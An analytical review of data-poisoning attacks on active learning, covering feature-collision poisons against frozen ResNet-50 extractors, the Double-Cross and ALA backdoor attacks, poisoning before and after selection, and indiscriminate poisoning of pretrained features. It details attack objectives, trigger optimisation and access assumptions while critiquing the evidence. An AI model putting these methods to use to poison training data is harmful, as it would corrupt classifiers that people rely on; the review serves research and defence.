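| Spoken commands | 1 | 0 | 20 | 10.9 | 72% |
| STL-10 | 2 | 70 | 90 | 14.4 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 84 | 104 | 8.7 | 27% |
| Spoken commands | 2 | 1 | 21 | 12.2 | 75% |

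The results are what one would expect if lost labels caused most of the harm. The four learners that gained at most one clean label lost between half and three-quarters of their advantage, while the two that gained 70 or more clean labels lost about a fifth and a quarter. The audio runs are especially suggestive because the two heads had almost the same number of clean labels and reached almost the same accuracy, 14.3% and 14.1%.

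This result would also be expected if the contradictory labels did most of the harm. Each query goes to either a clean example or a poison, so a learner with 70 more clean labels has 70 fewer contradictory ones. The six runs cannot separate the two explanations. The audio comparison is also weaker than it looks, because both learners' accuracy was already near chance and could not fall much further.

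### The missing control

Müller and Böttinger do not report training a head on the clean labels alone, which would have shown how much damage the poisons did beyond using up labels. If the 20 starting labels had given 55% on STL-10, for instance, that damage would have been about 20 points. For the two-layer heads, the equivalent test is to train on only the 90 or 104 clean labels. Neither test needs new labels or features, so the extra computing would have been trivial.

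Published results on other extractors offer a rough substitute. In *Low-Budget Active Learning through Entropic Optimal Transport*, Hajal, Besançon and Malick (2026) trained a single linear layer on fixed features from either DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, or SimCLR, an older method that also learns features from unlabelled images. With 20 randomly chosen labels, the linear layer averaged 60.3% on STL-10 with DINOv3 features and 51.4% with SimCLR features over ten runs.

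Müller and Böttinger's poisoned one-layer head had the same number of clean labels but reached 34.7%, 17 to 26 points lower. If 20 labels on ResNet-50 features would have given 51% to 60%, lost labels account for between half and two-thirds of the 51.5-point drop. The rest could come from damage to the head's weights caused by inexact collisions, or from slower learning from the clean examples, which were heavily outnumbered.

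How well ResNet-50 would do with 20 labels is uncertain. STL-10 should suit it, because the images come from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which developers usually train ResNet-50. But the learner needed 520 labels to reach 86.2% on a clean pool, while a linear layer on DINOv3 features reached 85.4% with 60 randomly chosen labels. ResNet-50 features in this set-up may well be much worse than either substitute when labels are very scarce.

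The evidence of damage beyond lost labels is weaker for the two-layer head on STL-10, which reached 70.0% with 90 clean labels and 430 poisons. Hajal and colleagues obtained 67.0% on SimCLR features with 60 random labels and no poisons, so 70.0% looks fairly ordinary for 90 clean labels, though it is about 15 points too low compared with DINOv3. These substitute baselines make such damage plausible for the one-layer head but don't establish it for either head.

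The comparison is not useful for CIFAR-10, because Müller and Böttinger's classifier was weak for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Their learner reached only 43.2% with 520 labels and no attacker, while 20 random labels on SimCLR features gave 53.1%.

Müller and Böttinger also did not test a learner that picks at random from the poisoned pool. On average, it would select about 56 poisons in 500 queries on STL-10 and about six on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy would have shown how much of the harm depends on the acquisition function.

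### Weak classifiers on two of the three datasets

Only the large drop on STL-10 started from a classifier accurate enough to be worth deploying. With a clean pool, the CIFAR-10 learner was wrong more than half the time and the audio learner about three-quarters of the time.

*Training with ML-labeled Data via Stochastic First- and Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) reports a better result on CIFAR-10 with the same extractor. Its linear classifier on frozen ResNet-50 features reached 86.47%, but it was trained on 5,000 labels, nearly ten times as many, which explains some of the gap. Image size may also have contributed. Developers usually enlarge small images to about 224 by 224 pixels for ResNet-50, but Müller and Böttinger describe the extractor as taking inputs of 32 by 32. An extractor trained on large photographs can extract little useful information from images that small.

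YAMNet's features were probably a poor match for the audio task. Its developers trained it to distinguish kinds of sound, and all ten commands are the same kind, speech.

The selection rates are still meaningful despite these weak baselines. If anything, poisons face more competition when the learner is unsure about most clean examples, and the learner still selected the poisons nearly every time. The fall in accuracy from 25.2% to 14.3%, however, gives little idea of what would happen to a good audio system, because the classifier was already bad at 25.2%.

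STL-10's images come from ImageNet, so ResNet-50 may have seen some of the test photographs during its original training. Developers who use active learning on unfamiliar material, such as microscope slides, would probably get lower accuracy without poisoning, so an attack could reduce it by less.

### How much the numbers could vary

Müller and Böttinger report one figure per table cell, without error bars or the number of repeats. The STL-10 test set contained about 500 images, so sampling error alone gives the 34.7% a margin of about four percentage points either way. The margins for the larger test sets are closer to one point.

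Differences between runs probably matter more. In the experiments of Hajal and colleagues, accuracy with 20 random labels had a standard deviation of three to five points on these two image datasets. Choosing the starting labels deliberately can make a much larger difference. On STL-10 with DINOv3 features, the selection method proposed by Hajal and colleagues reached 76.8% with 20 labels, 16.5 points above random choice. Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models*, found a larger effect on CIFAR-100. With 100 labels on DINOv2 features, a linear head reached 72.4% when the labelled images lay near cluster centres and 48.0% when they were chosen at random.

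Müller and Böttinger do not say how they chose their 20 starting labels. A one-layer head under attack gets no other clean labels, so its final accuracy could depend heavily on the choice. Noise could not plausibly explain a drop of 51.5 points. The 8.7-point drop for the two-layer head on CIFAR-10 is less certain, although accuracy fell in all six runs.

### One acquisition function and one budget

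The threat model assumes that the attacker does not know the acquisition function, but every learner in the experiment used entropy. According to the derivation in the previous section, the poisons should also fool learners that use margin or least confidence, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not include learners that select for diversity or request labels in batches.

Every run used as many queries as poisons. This is close to the worst case for the developer, since 500 poisons can use up all 500 queries. A larger budget would have been another simple way to test whether the harm comes mainly from lost labels or from contradictory labels damaging the head. With 1,000 queries, the same attack would leave the learner at least 500 clean labels. Accuracy might then recover almost completely if lost labels are the main cause, but more of the drop should persist if the contradictory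 labels damage the head.

To use up the learner's whole budget, an attacker needs at least as many poisons as the learner has queries. For a budget of 500, this was a little over 1% of the CIFAR-10 pool but 11% of the STL-10 pool. The 11% share is hard to reconcile with the "small number" of poisons in the threat model. The most dramatic result in the table comes from the pool with by far the highest share of poisons. The high share was probably not needed to reach that selection rate, since the one-layer learner on CIFAR-10 also chose all 500 poisons.

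### Whether annotators would notice

Müller and Böttinger conclude that the poisons are very hard for a person to detect. As evidence, they print four STL-10 images (a bird, a horse, a dog and a deer) before and after the change, and they published the complete set of audio files. The images in each pair look alike, but the researchers did not ask people to label poisons or pick them out, and they do not report how much the pixels changed.

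Such measurements would be useful because the objective, as written, barely limits the noise in the images. The penalty on the perturbation is 0.00001 times its length. In a 96 by 96 colour image, changing every pixel value by its full range would produce a perturbation about 42,000 long, which would add only 0.42 to the loss. The final loss on STL-10 was about 108, so the penalty does almost nothing to keep the image recognisable. If the code used squared lengths instead, the penalty would be substantial, because an average change of 10 per pixel value would add about 28.

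In the first case, the images presumably stayed recognisable because the search began at the original picture and stopped after at most 500 steps. This may be enough in practice, but it would not guarantee that the noise stays small on another dataset or extractor, so an attacker would have to check the results by eye.

### No known replication on newer extractors

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the experiment on DINOv2, DINOv3 or CLIP. A small one could have escaped notice, for example as a baseline in a paper on another subject. Several studies share part of the design:

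| Study | Extractor or model | Active selection | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupte and colleagues | Frozen DINOv2 and OpenCLIP | Yes | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues (2026) | Frozen DINOv2 and CLIP | Yes | No |
| *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* | CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder | No | Yes, to lower overall accuracy |
| Zhi and colleagues | LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 | Yes | Yes, to plant a backdoor |

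The closest later attack is in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025), by Zhi, Wang and colleagues. They present their attack as the first framework to exploit the acquisition function and do not cite Müller and Böttinger. Their attacker has full access to the current model and raises the uncertainty of each poison separately, without a feature collision. Their results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the 2021 results.

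*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) reports experiments on CLIP's encoder. One attack with 1,500 poisons cut accuracy by 41.2 points from 92.3%, but by only 4.4 points once the researchers constrained the poisoned samples. A newer extractor clearly does not by itself protect against poisons of unlimited strength, but poisons that must look natural may do much less damage.

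Current set-ups such as Nguyen and colleagues' still reuse the same saved features in every round, so a successful collision would last until the labelling budget ran out.

Producing that collision may be harder, though. Each of ResNet-50's 2,048 features is an average of non-negative values, so an image that activates nothing in the final layer has all-zero features. DINOv2 and DINOv3 rescale their final features to a roughly standard spread for every image, and developers often scale CLIP's features to a fixed length. This makes an all-zero vector practically impossible to produce, so the attacker has to choose another collision vector. Other vectors worked less well for Müller and Böttinger, and they might let a linear head become confident about the remaining poisons after a label or two. It is not known whether the attack would still work, but one experiment could answer this.

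Better features also reduce what an attacker can gain by using up labels. In experiments by Hajal and colleagues on STL-10 with DINOv3 features, 60 randomly chosen labels gave 85.4% accuracy, within a percentage point of what Müller and Böttinger's clean learner achieved with 520. A developer who starts with such an extractor and 60 trusted labels would have most of the available accuracy before the first query. An attacker could still waste the entire labelling budget, but the poisons would have to damage the head itself to bring accuracy down to anything like 35%.

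## Experiments with other attacks that steer selection

Feature collision is one of several ways to influence which examples an active learner sends for labelling. Most experiments with the other methods raise the model's uncertainty about each poisoned image separately and plant a backdoor instead of lowering overall accuracy. They show that an attacker can also steer learners that use margin or least-confidence sampling. The methods that steer selection best need access to the developer's current model, but a collision attack does not.

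### Early work on simpler classifiers

Researchers first studied attacks on the selection step in systems such as spam filters and intrusion detectors, where hostile users supply much of the data. In *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment*, Zhao, Long and colleagues (2012) proposed one attack that adds examples and another that deletes them. Both reduced the sampling efficiency of an active learner built on naive Bayes, so the learner gained less from its queries.

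Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) described the problem more broadly in *Adversarial Active Learning* and proposed software for testing it. They argued that security systems particularly need active learning because attackers keep changing what they send, so the classifier constantly needs new labels. The same attackers therefore have a motive and an opportunity to influence which examples get labeled.

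*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) credits Miller and colleagues with suggesting in 2014 that an attacker could steer a learner towards examples that teach it little or even harm it. Müller and Böttinger later demonstrated something close to this.

### Double-Cross

Double-Cross plants a backdoor in a deployed classifier that its owner keeps retraining on new data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a filter that blocks racist advertisements. The attacker uploads harmless advertisements that carry a faint noise pattern, the trigger. The filter has low confidence in its predictions for these advertisements, so it sends them to annotators, who correctly label them as acceptable. After retraining, the filter associates the pattern with acceptable content, and the attacker can get a racist advertisement through by adding the pattern to it.

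The learner in their experiments receives images as a stream and sends an image for labelling whenever its margin is below 0.3. It can send any number of images, so a poison can be selected without displacing a clean image. Selection is therefore easier to achieve than in Müller and Böttinger's experiment, where each poison had to have the highest score in the whole pool.

The trigger has to make the model uncertain but be faint enough for annotators to overlook. The attacker trains a second neural network, called a generator, to produce such triggers. At each training step, the attacker measures the trigger's length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes). If the length falls outside a chosen range, the generator receives a penalty based on that length. The range has a lower limit because the generator could otherwise shrink the trigger to nothing.

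If the length is acceptable, the attacker adds the trigger to an image of the target class and submits the result to the victim's model. The penalty at this stage depends on the attacker's access:

- With **grey-box** access, the attacker sees the model's class probabilities and knows the acquisition function. The penalty is 100 times the margin.
- With **black-box** access, the attacker sees only the predicted class and does not know the acquisition function. The penalty is 10 if the model classifies the image correctly and zero otherwise.

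The black-box rule uses misclassification as a sign that the model is probably uncertain about an image. This is only a rough guide, since models can misclassify images with high confidence.

Neither penalty measures whether the trigger will change the model's behaviour after retraining. The attacker instead relies on repeating the same trigger on every poison, so that the model learns to connect it with the target class. Once the backdoor is in place, the attacker can also make the trigger stronger, because no annotator reviews the images that exploit it. This raised the success rate in the experiments.

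Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues summarise their results on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as a success rate of over 90% with no loss of accuracy on normal images. With black-box access, however, the average success rate over all ten classes was 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and 48.1% on SVHN. The 90% figure is therefore not typical of attacks on the two smaller datasets, though these lower rates would still be serious for a content filter.

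The attack needed few poisons relative to the training data. In an ImageNet experiment targeting the Rottweiler class, at most 778 of the 1.2 million training images in a round carried the trigger. Using 256 triggered images in each of two rounds worked better than using 512 in one, so an attacker can keep the number in any one round low by spreading them over several rounds.

Selecting more poisons did not always make the backdoor stronger. For trucks in CIFAR-10, 500 triggered images over 50 rounds gave a success rate of 70.7%, while 14,385 triggered images for the digit 5 in SVHN gave only 54.4%. The attack requires poisons to be selected, but its success also depends heavily on how well the model learns the trigger.

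The main practical obstacle to Double-Cross is the number of queries it needs, which reached about 520,000 when training a generator for ImageNet. A public service might answer that many, but a developer who is still building a classifier often has no such service to query. Double-Cross is therefore better suited to attacking deployed systems, whereas a collision attacker can prepare poisons before the developer has trained a head.

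### The SageMaker test

In June 2020, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried their triggered images on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial machine learning platform with a data labelling service. They attacked a ResNet-50 classifier they had set up themselves, so no customer was at risk.

All the triggered images passed the platform's default selection rule, which sent any image with a margin below 0.5 to annotators. This result was close to guaranteed because the researchers reused images from their earlier attack on ResNet-50, where the threshold had been 0.3. The useful finding is that a commercial service used margin sampling by default, with a looser threshold than the one in the experiments.

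The labelling test was more informative. The researchers submitted 1,000 images in two sets of 500, one for each kind of access. Each set had 100 images from each of five classes: recreational vehicles, Rottweilers, crayfish, hummingbirds and great grey owls. The first three were target classes, each with 35 triggered images per set, which made 210 triggered images and 790 clean ones in total. Three paid workers labelled each image, choosing one of the five classes or "unsure".

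The workers gave 206 of the 210 triggered images (98.1%) the label the attacker wanted, and gave 99.1% of clean images the correct label. They marked the other four triggered images, all of crayfish, "unsure".

The attacker wanted workers to give the correct label, so the test measured whether they could still recognise the pictures, not whether they could spot tampering. In keeping with the platform's guidelines, nobody had warned them about manipulated images. The five classes were also so different that they were hard to confuse. Annotators who had to tell apart similar dog breeds or grades of tumour might make more mistakes on noisy images.

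Even so, this is useful evidence for the collision attack, which also depends on annotators giving poisons their usual labels. Müller and Böttinger did not test that attack on people. The comparison is imperfect because Double-Cross directly limits the length of its trigger, while the collision objective may barely restrict the noise.

When the model was confident about an image, SageMaker also accepted the model's own label and added the image to the training set, which could make poisoning easier. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that an attacker could design triggered images that the model would confidently classify as the target class. Those images would enter the training data without anyone seeing them. The researchers did not test this.

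### ALA

In the ALA attack, which Zhi and colleagues published in August 2025, the attacker uses full access to the victim's current model to calculate exactly how uncertain the model is about each backdoored image.

The victim is a classifier trained on ordinary images that must adapt to distorted ones. For CIFAR-10, Zhi and colleagues applied blur, noise and other distortions to each test image until the model misclassified it, which gave a pool of about 10,000 images. The learner requests labels for 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds and continues training the same network after each round.

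The attacker prepares the poisons in four steps:

1. Rank the pool by entropy and work down the list, labelling images by hand, until there are enough from the target class.
2. Make 100 altered versions of each chosen image by adding noise, blurring it or changing its brightness and contrast.
3. Add the trigger to every version, calculate the model's entropy for each, and keep the version with the highest value.
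4. Remove the trigger from that version and repeat from step 2, up to 15 times.

The first step requires a lot of labelling. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attacker needs 50 images from one class. If the ten classes are about equally common near the top of the ranking, the attacker has to label roughly 500 images to find them, half as many as the victim labels in the entire experiment.

Zhi and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. The more effective one, SIG, overlays faint waves of light and dark on the image. At a 0.5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 it gave these results, where "backdoor success" is the share of triggered test images that the final model assigns to the target class:

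| Acquisition function | Poisons selected, before optimisation | Poisons selected, after 15 iterations | Backdoor success, before optimisation | Backdoor success, after 15 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

Optimisation tripled the selection rate under entropy and least confidence but barely changed it under random selection. A random learner labels 10% of the pool whatever its contents, so it should select about 10% of the poisons, optimised or not. The gap between 8.6% and 89.4% is therefore good evidence that the attacker was exploiting the acquisition function.

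The gain in backdoor success was smaller. Even without a backdoor, the success rate would be about 10%, because roughly a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class. Success exceeded that level by about 34 points under entropy sampling and 6 under random selection. When Zhi and colleagues forced the learner to take all the poisons in the first round, success reached only 46.0%, so better selection could not have added much. Least-confidence sampling slightly exceeded this estimated ceiling, at 48.2%, probably because of variation between runs.

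#### Weaker results under margin

Margin sampling was much harder to exploit. The attacker maximised entropy in every run, even when the learner used a different acquisition function. Raising entropy lowers the margin only if the two most probable classes end up with similar probabilities. The difference was even larger on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The learner selected 86.2% of poisons under entropy and 11.8% under margin, barely more than the 9.4% it selected at random.

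This shows that an attack tuned to one uncertainty score can lose most of its effect under another. It does not show that margin sampling is safe, because Double-Cross reduced the margin directly, and an ALA attacker who knew the acquisition function could try the same.

Feature collision, which Müller and Böttinger tested only with entropy, could have the same problem in a large pool. Suppose the labels collected at the collision vector lead the head to predict 18% for one class and 16% for the next. The entropy is still high, but the margin is 0.02, and a pool of 40,000 clean images may well contain many with smaller margins.

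#### Selection in the first round

Nearly all the ALA poisons that the learner selected were chosen in the first round. Under entropy sampling with 15 iterations, it had selected 89.4% of the poisons by the end of round one, and the figure was still 89.4% after round ten, when it had labelled another 900 images. Zhi and colleagues suggest that retraining shifted the model's decision boundaries, so the remaining poisons were no longer uncertain.

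The poisons' labels may be another reason. All of ALA's poisons belong to the same class, so labeling one can make the model more confident about the others. Colliding poisons avoid this because their labels conflict.

The two attacks also use very different shares of the labelling budget. If the pool has 10,000 images, ALA's poisons take up about 45 of the learner's 1,000 labels, or 4.5%. The collision attack took up between 83% and 100% of the budget. ALA therefore wastes few labels, and its high selection rate is not evidence that it could exhaust a budget.

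However, those 45 labels are all in the first batch of 100 and are all for the same class. A developer who counted the labels for each class in each batch would have a good chance of noticing. Müller and Böttinger's attacker avoids this imbalance by using equal numbers of samples from every class.

#### The trigger and the headline figure

Zhi and colleagues' headline success rate of 94% comes from SVHN with 1% poisoning. Random selection reached 84.4% in the same setting, so steering the learner added only about ten percentage points. The advantage was larger at 0.5% poisoning, where the attack succeeded 93.0% of the time with entropy selection and 64.6% with random selection. Control over selection seems to matter most when the attacker has few poisons, because random selection picks up enough by chance when there are more.

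Their second trigger, taken from an earlier clean-label attack known as CL, had the opposite problem. With 1% poisoning on SVHN, the entropy-based learner selected 67.3% of the CL poisons, but the final success rate was 10.1%, which means the backdoor did not work at all. Forcing the learner to select every poison in the first round also gave 10.1%. A selection rate alone is therefore weak evidence of harm to the model.

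Clean accuracy did not fall in any of these runs. For the SIG trigger at 0.5% on CIFAR-10, the poisoned models scored between 55.2% and 57.8% on the clean distorted images, while a model trained without poisons scored 55.0%. The test images were also the pool images, so some had served as training examples for the poisoned and unpoisoned models alike.

#### Transfer to an unknown model

ALA's advantage disappeared when the attacker did not have the victim's model. Zhi and colleagues prepared poisons on one network and tested them on networks with a different architecture, or with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Selection rates and backdoor success fell to about the level of random selection. Standard methods for making attacks transfer between models, such as optimising against several networks at once, did not help.

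They give no figures for these tests, so readers cannot tell how close to random the results were. Their explanation is plausible: two equally accurate networks can be uncertain about different images because their decision boundaries differ. Few outsiders would have an up-to-date copy of the victim's weights before each selection round, so ALA is better evidence of what an insider or intruder could do than of the risk from strangers who upload images.

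### Poisoning before and after selection

Attackers could avoid having to get poisoned examples selected by tampering with examples after the learner has chosen them. In *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Mendez (2025) measured how much this helps. Tampering after selection requires access to the batch on its way to training, which an outside labelling contractor might have, whereas poisoning the pool before selection requires access to the incoming data.

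The learner was a small image network. In each of 15 rounds, it requested labels for the 1,500 examples with the least confident predictions. Mendez used two backdoor triggers: LIRA, which adds a faint noise pattern, and WaNet, which slightly warps the image. The table gives the backdoor success rates with 1% poisoning, including those on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset | Trigger | Poisoned before selection | Poisoned after selection |
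|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LIRA | 86.8% | 99.7% |
| MNIST | WaNet | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| GTSRB | LIRA | 53.7% | 75.4% |
| GTSRB | WaNet | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LIRA | 81.5% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 51.0% | 89.3% |

Poisoning examples after selection did better than poisoning them in the pool in all six comparisons, and also in all six at 5% poisoning. According to Mendez, this is because the model trains on every example poisoned after selection but may never select one poisoned in the pool.

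The two percentages have different bases, 1% of the whole pool and 1% of each batch, but they would yield about the same number of labeled poisons if the learner treated poisons like any other image. On CIFAR-10, the pool of 47,400 images would contain 474 poisons. The learner labels 22,500 images in total, just under half the pool, so it would pick up about 225 poisons. Poisoning 1% of every batch also gives 225. If the numbers were as planned, the gap for WaNet must come from the learner selecting poisons less often than clean images, selecting them later, or both.

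Mendez did not design the triggers to attract selection, so these results are a baseline for attacks such as Double-Cross and ALA. They suggest that an ordinary backdoor trigger can become much less effective when an acquisition function selects the data, but that it often still works when the learner labels half the pool. Developers with a small labeling budget would presumably select fewer of these poisons.

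The success rates before selection may also be too high for an attacker who can only add images. Mendez treats clean-label poisoning as a separate method and did not use it in this comparison, so the poisoned images apparently carried the attacker's label. Human annotators would instead give each image its true label.

In a separate experiment with clean labels, Mendez poisoned only images of the target class that the learner had already selected. On CIFAR-10, triggers that covered the whole image had success rates between 81% and 92% against the small network. On GTSRB, LIRA's success rate against a ResNet was only 0.04%. Mendez attributes this partly to the number of classes, since a batch spread over 43 classes may contain few images of the target class, the only ones this attack can poison.

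Another of Mendez's experiments suggests a possible problem for attacks that rely on uncertainty. Mendez compared poisoning the selected images the model was most certain about with poisoning those it was least certain about. For the small network on CIFAR-10, with 5% poisoning and batches of 1,500, backdoor success was 89.8% when the most certain images were poisoned and 33.1% when the least certain were. If this held generally, making the model less certain about poisoned images would get them selected but make them less effective.

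It may not hold for clean-label attacks, however. A model that clearly recognises a mislabelled image has to rely on the trigger to fit the label. In a clean-label attack, the image's content already predicts the label, so the trigger might contribute more when the image is hard to recognise. ALA's results fit this explanation reasonably well, since its uncertain poisons produced backdoors almost as strong as the estimated ceiling.

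Mendez describes the loss of clean accuracy across the experiments as minimal, but some of the losses reported in the thesis are large. Poisoning the most certain images lowered the small network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine percentage points. For a ResNet on GTSRB, the listed drop is 0.66, apparently 66 points, since the thesis gives accuracy as a fraction. That model's backdoor success rate of 94.6% is little evidence that it learned the trigger, because a model that puts almost every image in the target class would also score highly on triggered images.

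### How the attacks compare with feature collision

| Attack | Aim | Knowledge or access needed | Extractor | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, Müller and Böttinger | Lower overall accuracy | The extractor's weights, and a way to add examples to the pool | Frozen | Fell by 9 to 52 points |
| Double-Cross, grey-box, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Backdoor | The model's class probabilities, through queries, and the acquisition function | Trained | No loss reported |
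| Double-Cross, black-box, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Backdoor | The model's predicted classes, through queries | Trained | No loss reported |
| ALA, Zhi and colleagues | Backdoor | All weights of the current model, and a way to alter incoming examples | Trained | No clear loss |
| Poisoning before selection, Mendez | Backdoor | A way to alter the pool, apparently including labels | Trained | Small loss reported |
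| Poisoning after selection, Mendez | Backdoor | A way to alter selected examples, apparently including labels | Trained | Small loss reported |

The backdoor experiments add evidence that acquisition functions can be manipulated, but they cannot confirm the loss of accuracy that Müller and Böttinger measured. The evidence for manipulation now comes from more than one research group and covers several datasets and all three standard uncertainty scores.

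The collision attacker needs access only to the public part of the victim's model, yet the table shows that it achieves selection rates as high as those of an ALA attacker with full access. This unusual combination is possible because the extractor is frozen.

### Why the extractor can be enough

An ALA attacker looks for images near one particular model's decision boundaries. Those boundaries depend on the model's training data and random starting weights, so the attacker needs the model itself to find them. A collision attacker only has to make the poisons' features match, which can be checked with the extractor alone.

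For a linear head, a short calculation shows how little the rest of the model matters. Let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the head's weights for two classes, and suppose that the features of two poisons $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the collision vector. The lead of class $a$ over class $b$ can then differ between the two poisons by at most

$$|(w_a-w_b)^{\top}(f(x_1)-f(x_2))|\;\le\;2\varepsilon\,\|w_a-w_b\|_2$$

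The biases cancel out, so the head affects the bound only through the size of its weights, and the attacker can reduce $\varepsilon$ without knowing the head. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough and the weights are not very large, every linear head a developer might train will give the two poisons nearly the same prediction. No comparable bound exists for an ALA poison moved to another network, because the extractor changes too and the features can change by any amount.

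The bound guarantees only that the predictions agree. If they agreed but were confident, the learner would select none of the poisons, so the uncertainty has to come from the conflicting labels. An ALA attacker has to find uncertainty that already exists in the victim's model, whereas a collision attacker creates the conditions for the victim's own training to produce it.

Knowing a frozen extractor might also make ALA easier to transfer. An attacker could collect labelled images, train a substitute head on the public features and alter each poison to make the substitute more uncertain about it. With a linear head, cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights, training has a single best solution, so random starting weights would no longer matter if both heads trained to completion. The substitute would still differ from the real head because it learned from different labels, and the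 difference could be large when the developer has only 20 labels. None of these experiments tested this approach.

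## Poisoned features without active selection, and unlearnable data without an attacker

Müller and Böttinger's attack depends on a frozen extractor that the attacker can copy and on a learner that prefers uncertain examples. Other studies involve only one of these conditions. Without active selection, a poison can reliably change one chosen prediction, but natural-looking poisons lower overall accuracy only moderately. Even on untampered data, active learners can waste labels on examples they cannot learn.

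### One poison for one target

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) used a feature collision to control a single prediction. The attack minimises nearly the same expression as Müller and Böttinger's, but replaces the collision vector with the features of one target image. Training then moves the head's decision boundary to put the poison in its labelled class, and the target usually ends up in that class too. With a frozen InceptionV3 network and 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, one poison image was enough to get the target misclassified in all 1,099 trials. Overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points.

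The success rate was perfect partly because the head had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit every label, including the poison's. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% is not generally achievable. Still, the tiny loss of accuracy shows that a collision does not by itself make a classifier worse at everything.

The attack was much harder when all the layers were trainable. Training changed the early layers so that the poison's features moved back among those of the poison's own class, and the final decision boundary barely moved. The attack required about 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the target image blended in, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

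### Lowering overall accuracy through a trusted extractor

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang, Kamath and Yu, 2024) examines whether an attacker can ruin a classifier whose extractor is fixed and trustworthy. The attacker knows the clean training data, the extractor's weights and the training procedure. Each poisoned image keeps the correct label of the image it was made from, and the developer trains a linear head on all the clean and poisoned images.

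They tested two settings, both with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. In the same-dataset setting, the extractor was a ResNet-18 pre-trained on those images without labels, and the clean head reached 89.7%. In the transfer setting, the extractor was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, and the clean head reached 93.0%. The poison fraction is the ratio of poisons to clean images, so 3% means 1,500 poisons.

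Input-space attacks adjust the pixels of the poisons directly. The stronger of the two that Lu and colleagues tried, gradient cancelling, begins by choosing head weights $\hat w$ that classify badly. It then changes the poisons until

$$\nabla_w \ell(\text{clean data};\hat w)+\nabla_w \ell(\text{poisons};\hat w)=0$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. At that point the poisons pull the weights exactly as hard as the clean data does, in the opposite direction. For a linear head trained with cross-entropy, any such point is a minimum of the loss, so training tends to end there.

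In a feature-targeted attack, the attacker again chooses bad weights, but applies gradient cancelling to feature vectors instead of pixels, then looks for images that have those features. One way to find them is with a decoder, a network trained to turn features back into images. The other is feature matching, which minimises the distance to the desired features plus a penalty for changing the image. This is almost the collision objective, except that each poison has its own target features.

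The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. "Constrained" means the attack had to keep pixel values in the normal range and the images close to their originals.

| Setting and attack | 3% poisons | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, gradient cancelling, unconstrained | 29.5 | 36.1 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Same dataset, gradient cancelling, constrained | 2.5 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 14.4 |
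| Same dataset, decoder | 4.2 | 5.1 | 11.1 | 17.5 |
| Same dataset, feature matching | 6.3 | 7.4 | 13.6 | 20.5 |
| Transfer, gradient cancelling, unconstrained | 39.4 | 40.2 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Transfer, gradient cancelling, constrained | 4.4 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| Transfer, decoder | 5.1 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 19.0 |
| Transfer, feature matching | 21.5 | 28.0 | 35.1 | 42.3 |

The unconstrained results do not show a realistic threat to a pool of labelled pictures. At a 3% poison fraction, the poisons' values were about 100 times larger than those of clean images in the same-dataset setting and 290 times larger in the transfer setting, which is too large for an ordinary image file to store. The poisons also showed nothing recognisable, so an annotator could not have given them the labels the attack assumes.

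Feature matching in the transfer setting has a milder version of the same problem. Of its 1,500 poisons, 181 had abnormally large values, and removing them cut the loss from 21.5 points to 7.2, so an eighth of the poisons caused about two-thirds of the damage. With a weaker penalty on changes to the image, removal cut the loss from 33.5 points to 6.7.

Lu and colleagues conclude that transfer learning is easier to poison. That holds in every row of the table, but once the abnormal images are removed, the gap for feature matching is small, with a drop of 7.2 points in the transfer setting and 6.3 in the other. Losses with other extractors were similar after the same clean-up, with 1,500 poisons causing a drop of 6.3 points on a vision transformer and 7.1 on CLIP's image encoder.

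The exception was PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images that a classifier must label as containing cancer or not. The researchers used 5,000 clean training images and at most 150 poisons, and accuracy fell 15.3 points, from 79.1% to 63.8%. Since guessing gives about 50% on a two-class task, the head lost roughly half its advantage over guessing. They suggest that the head is more fragile when the new images are very different from the everyday photographs used to train the extractor. Developers are most likely to need active learning for such specialised images, because they can't download labels for them.

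The constrained attacks do much less damage because it is hard to produce images with the right features. When Lu and colleagues gave the head poisoned feature vectors directly, 1,500 of them lowered accuracy by 43.0 points in the transfer setting. Most of that damage disappeared when the vectors had to come from natural-looking images. Müller and Böttinger's attacker has an easier task in this respect, because the images can share any point in feature space and small errors matter only if the head learns to use them. Each of Lu and colleagues' poisons must land near a particular point to move the weights in the intended direction.

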